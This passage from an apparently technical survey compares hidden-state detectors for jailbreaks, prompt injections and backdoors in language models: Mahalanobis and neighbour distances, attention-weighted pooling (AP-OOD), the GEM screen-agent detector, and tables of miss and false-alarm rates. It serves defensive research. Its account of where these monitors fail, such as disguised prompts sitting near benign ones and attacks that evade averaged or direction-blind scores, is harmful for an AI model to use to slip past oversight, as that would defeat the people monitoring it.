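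The same paper argues that jailbreak prompts move closer to benign prompts in later layers. If so, a density score from a late layer alone would make them look normal. The paper's detector, which follows a prompt's benign neighbours across layers, had an average AUC of 0.94 over ten attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

In *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), linear classifiers trained on each layer's last-token vectors separated harmful from benign requests much less well when an attack had disguised the harmful ones. This result concerns linear separation rather than density, but if the two groups overlap, a density detector would also have difficulty telling them apart.

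The conversations in Feng and colleagues' benchmark include the model's answers, which may be one reason the distance helped detect jailbreaks there. A harmful answer can reveal the intent behind a disguised prompt. *TrajGuard* (2026) uses this by tracking the Mahalanobis distance from benign examples at selected layers while the model writes its response.

The optimal ranking also depends on the density of attacks, which a detector fitted only to normal prompts cannot estimate. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem that no method trained only on normal data can perfectly detect every kind of unfamiliar input.

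Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, found that detectors of this kind tend to confuse unfamiliar benign inputs with malicious ones. Their own detector therefore uses both benign and malicious reference examples. A small network learns a projection that separates the two groups, and the detector scores an input by comparing its Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances to each group.

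Suppose a harmless Swahili prompt is at distance 100 from the benign examples and 101 from the malicious ones, while a jailbreak prompt is at distance 60 from the benign examples and 50 from the malicious ones. Distance from the benign examples alone makes the Swahili prompt look more suspicious. Subtracting the distance from the malicious examples gives the Swahili prompt a score of −1 and the jailbreak a score of 10, which correctly ranks the jailbreak as more suspicious. However, a new kind of attack that is far from both groups may now pass as well.

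### How averaging hides the tokens that matter

Even a perfect reference set is of little use if the feature vector has lost the signs of an attack. Suppose a text has 200 tokens whose values in some direction vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their average then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$. If an attack moves one token's value by 10, the average moves by only 0.05, which is less than the ordinary variation between texts.

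Averages can also hide a difference that affects every token. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which each normal text has one token near (1,1) and one near (−1,−1), while each abnormal text has one near (−1,1) and one near (1,−1). Every text's average is close to (0,0), so a detector that uses only averages cannot separate the two groups.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions. AP-OOD learns these directions, and each direction $w_j$ also determines how much each token counts. The weight of token $s$, with vector $z_s$, is

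$$a_{js} = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_s}}{\sum_t e^{\beta\, w_j \cdot z_t}}$$

so tokens with a large value along $w_j$ dominate the average. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strongly. AP-OOD computes the same kind of weighted average, $\mu_j$, over all tokens of all reference texts, and the squared distance of a new text is

$$d^2 = \sum_j \Big( w_j \cdot \sum_s a_{js} z_s - w_j \cdot \mu_j \Big)^2$$

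Training selects the directions $w_j$ that minimise the average of $d^2$ over normal texts, minus $\sum_j \ln \|w_j\|^2$. Without the second term, the best solution would be to set every $w_j$ to zero. If $\beta = 0$, all tokens count equally, and if there are also as many directions as coordinates, the formula becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-token example with $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the tokens of a normal text have values of 2 and −2 along $w$, and their weighted average is 1.93. For an abnormal text, both values and their average are 0. In the 200-token example, if $w$ has length 1 and points in the direction of the change, the displaced token raises the weighted average from about 1 to 9.9. But AP-OOD can learn its directions from normal texts alone, and then nothing guarantees that any of them matches the change an attack causes.

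Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles and on one that translates English into French. The task was to detect inputs from other sources, such as CNN and Daily Mail articles, online forums or medical texts. The table gives results for vectors from the models' encoders. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar texts that the detector accepts as normal when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal texts close to a single point. Like the first two methods, it starts from averaged token vectors.

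| Detector | AUC, summarisation | Missed | AUC, CNN and Daily Mail only | Missed | AUC, translation | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 40% | 0.690 | 92% | 0.710 | 80% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.804 | 61% | 0.543 | 99% | 0.710 | 80% |
| Deep SVDD | 0.916 | 28% | 0.758 | 74% | 0.697 | 83% |
| AP-OOD | 0.989 | 5% | 0.975 | 13% | 0.748 | 75% |

The improvement on summarisation is large, especially for news from other publishers. All the methods did poorly on translation. AP-OOD did somewhat better with vectors from the decoder, missing 70% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 77% for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own output.

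These experiments contain no attacks. Detecting an unfamiliar publisher is useful for summarisers, which have responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. But flagging 87% of CNN and Daily Mail articles would be a serious fault in an attack detector for a chat model. Better pooling makes the detector more sensitive to every difference from the reference set, including harmless ones.

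Results from chat models confirm that averaging is risky. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, tested a nearest-neighbour detector for attacks on two models. With averaged vectors, the detector flagged more than 80% of benign texts. Last-token vectors worked much better. Averaging scores over tokens can also fail. Feng and colleagues found that average perplexity worked well on flattery, where many words are unusual, but not on deception about tools, where only a few are.

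### Agents that operate screens

The reference assumption is easier to meet when a system has a narrow task. In *GEM*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that carry out instructions on a phone or computer by looking at the screen. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, on a collection of tasks from more than 70 Android apps. Each normal example was a screenshot with an instruction, and the detector had to flag examples from eight other collections.

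GEM computes the mean of all normal feature vectors and each vector's distance from that mean. These distances form several clusters, so GEM fits a mixture of one-dimensional Gaussians to them, choosing the number of Gaussians by a standard criterion that penalises complexity. GEM accepts a new input if the input's distance from the mean is within a set number of standard deviations of any Gaussian's centre, and flags it otherwise.

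This solves the empty-middle problem without using labels. In the example with coding questions and recipes, all normal prompts lie about 10 units from the mean, so GEM would flag an attack at a distance of 0. Estimating densities in one dimension also takes few examples. But the distance doesn't capture direction, so an input 10 units from the mean in a different direction from the normal prompts would pass as normal.

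GEM's accuracy was between 99% and 100% on the phone and web collections, and 90% and 97% on the two desktop ones. The best of the simpler detectors, which used vectors from a single layer, had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.90. The ninth of the model's 28 layers gave the best single-layer result on four of the eight collections.

Accuracy is this high partly because the task is easy, since screenshots from a desktop computer or a web browser look different from those of an Android phone. The other collections also contain ordinary tasks, not attacks. In this domain, however, flagging something merely because it is unfamiliar can be right. Wu and colleagues had the agent pass flagged steps to a larger model, so a false alarm leads to one extra request instead of a refusal. The share of correct actions on a mixed test set rose from 49% to 59%.

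GEM failed on models already trained on the supposedly unfamiliar data. GEM's accuracy on phones was only 33% for two versions of OS-Atlas, which had been trained on most of the phone collections. A general-purpose chat model is trained on far more kinds of text, so a similar failure is likely.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) studies another narrow task, robot control. It recommends the Mahalanobis distance as the default for detecting failures of fine-tuned models, because the distance needs no additional training. It computes the distance separately for each token, which avoids the pooling problem.

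### Comparison with detectors that have seen attacks

Many recent detectors for chat models combine hidden-state distances with examples of attacks. A simple one, by Azov and colleagues, stores the last-token vectors of about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious inputs. For each new input, it finds the 3 to 11 most similar stored vectors in each of a range of layers, then averages the share of malicious neighbours across the layers. The malicious inputs include jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker places in the material a model processes).

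This is not a density score, because it depends only on which kind of example is more common nearby. But it tests the reference assumption in a similar way. Azov and colleagues set each threshold to flag at most 0.1% of benign inputs in a validation set and then measured the error rates on new data. The table shows their results for text. It includes the nearest-neighbour version of the contrastive method by Hua and colleagues, a filter based on perplexity, a classifier called PIShield that uses last-token vectors from one layer, and GPT-4.1 Mini, which simply reads the prompt and judges it:

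| Detector | Benign texts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious neighbours, Gemma 3 | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| Share of malicious neighbours, Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 32% |
| Share of malicious neighbours, SmolVLM2 | 0.2% | 30% | 76% |
| Contrastive neighbours, Gemma 3 | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| Contrastive neighbours, Phi-3.5 | 32% | 17% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 33% | 99% | 67% |
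| PIShield | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0% | 7% | 1% |

Every detector with a threshold exceeded the intended false positive rate of 0.1%, by factors from 2 to 1,000. PIShield, a trained classifier, had the highest rate. For Gemma 3, most of the simple neighbour method's false positives came from two ordinary collections of questions and instructions. Detectors therefore still need representative benign examples, even when examples of attacks are available.

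GPT-4.1 Mini did best overall, but using it requires running a separate model to generate a verdict. The neighbour method needs only one pass through the protected model and a search, which together took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for a 1,000-token text.

The best layers for the neighbour method on text also varied, falling in the first half of Gemma 3 and Phi-3.5 but in the second half of SmolVLM2. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar variation for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input activates), so its method monitors all layers. For each layer, the method takes the change in the last token's vector from that layer to the next and divides every coordinate by its standard deviation on clean data. For Llama 3 8B, this requires 4,096 standard deviations per layer instead of the 8.4 million distinct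 entries of a full covariance matrix. The rescaling gives more weight to coordinates that barely vary in normal use. According to the paper, the signs of misbehaviour are strongest in these coordinates, but the rescaling also amplifies their noise.

None of these experiments tests plain KDE, and few measure the separate contribution of a density score from benign prompts. The most plausible advantage of such a score is in detecting new kinds of attack. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test of a BERT classifier trained on all but one category of jailbreak and then tested on the omitted category. The classifier detected every prompt in one omitted category, but it was less likely to detect jailbreaks whose strategy differed more from those in the other categories.

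Feng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that density can fill this gap, since their guard model was trained on harmful conversations but no jailbreaks. They also compared adding density with using a larger guard model. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance and perplexity caught an average of 29.9% across the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure, while a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone caught 28.5%.
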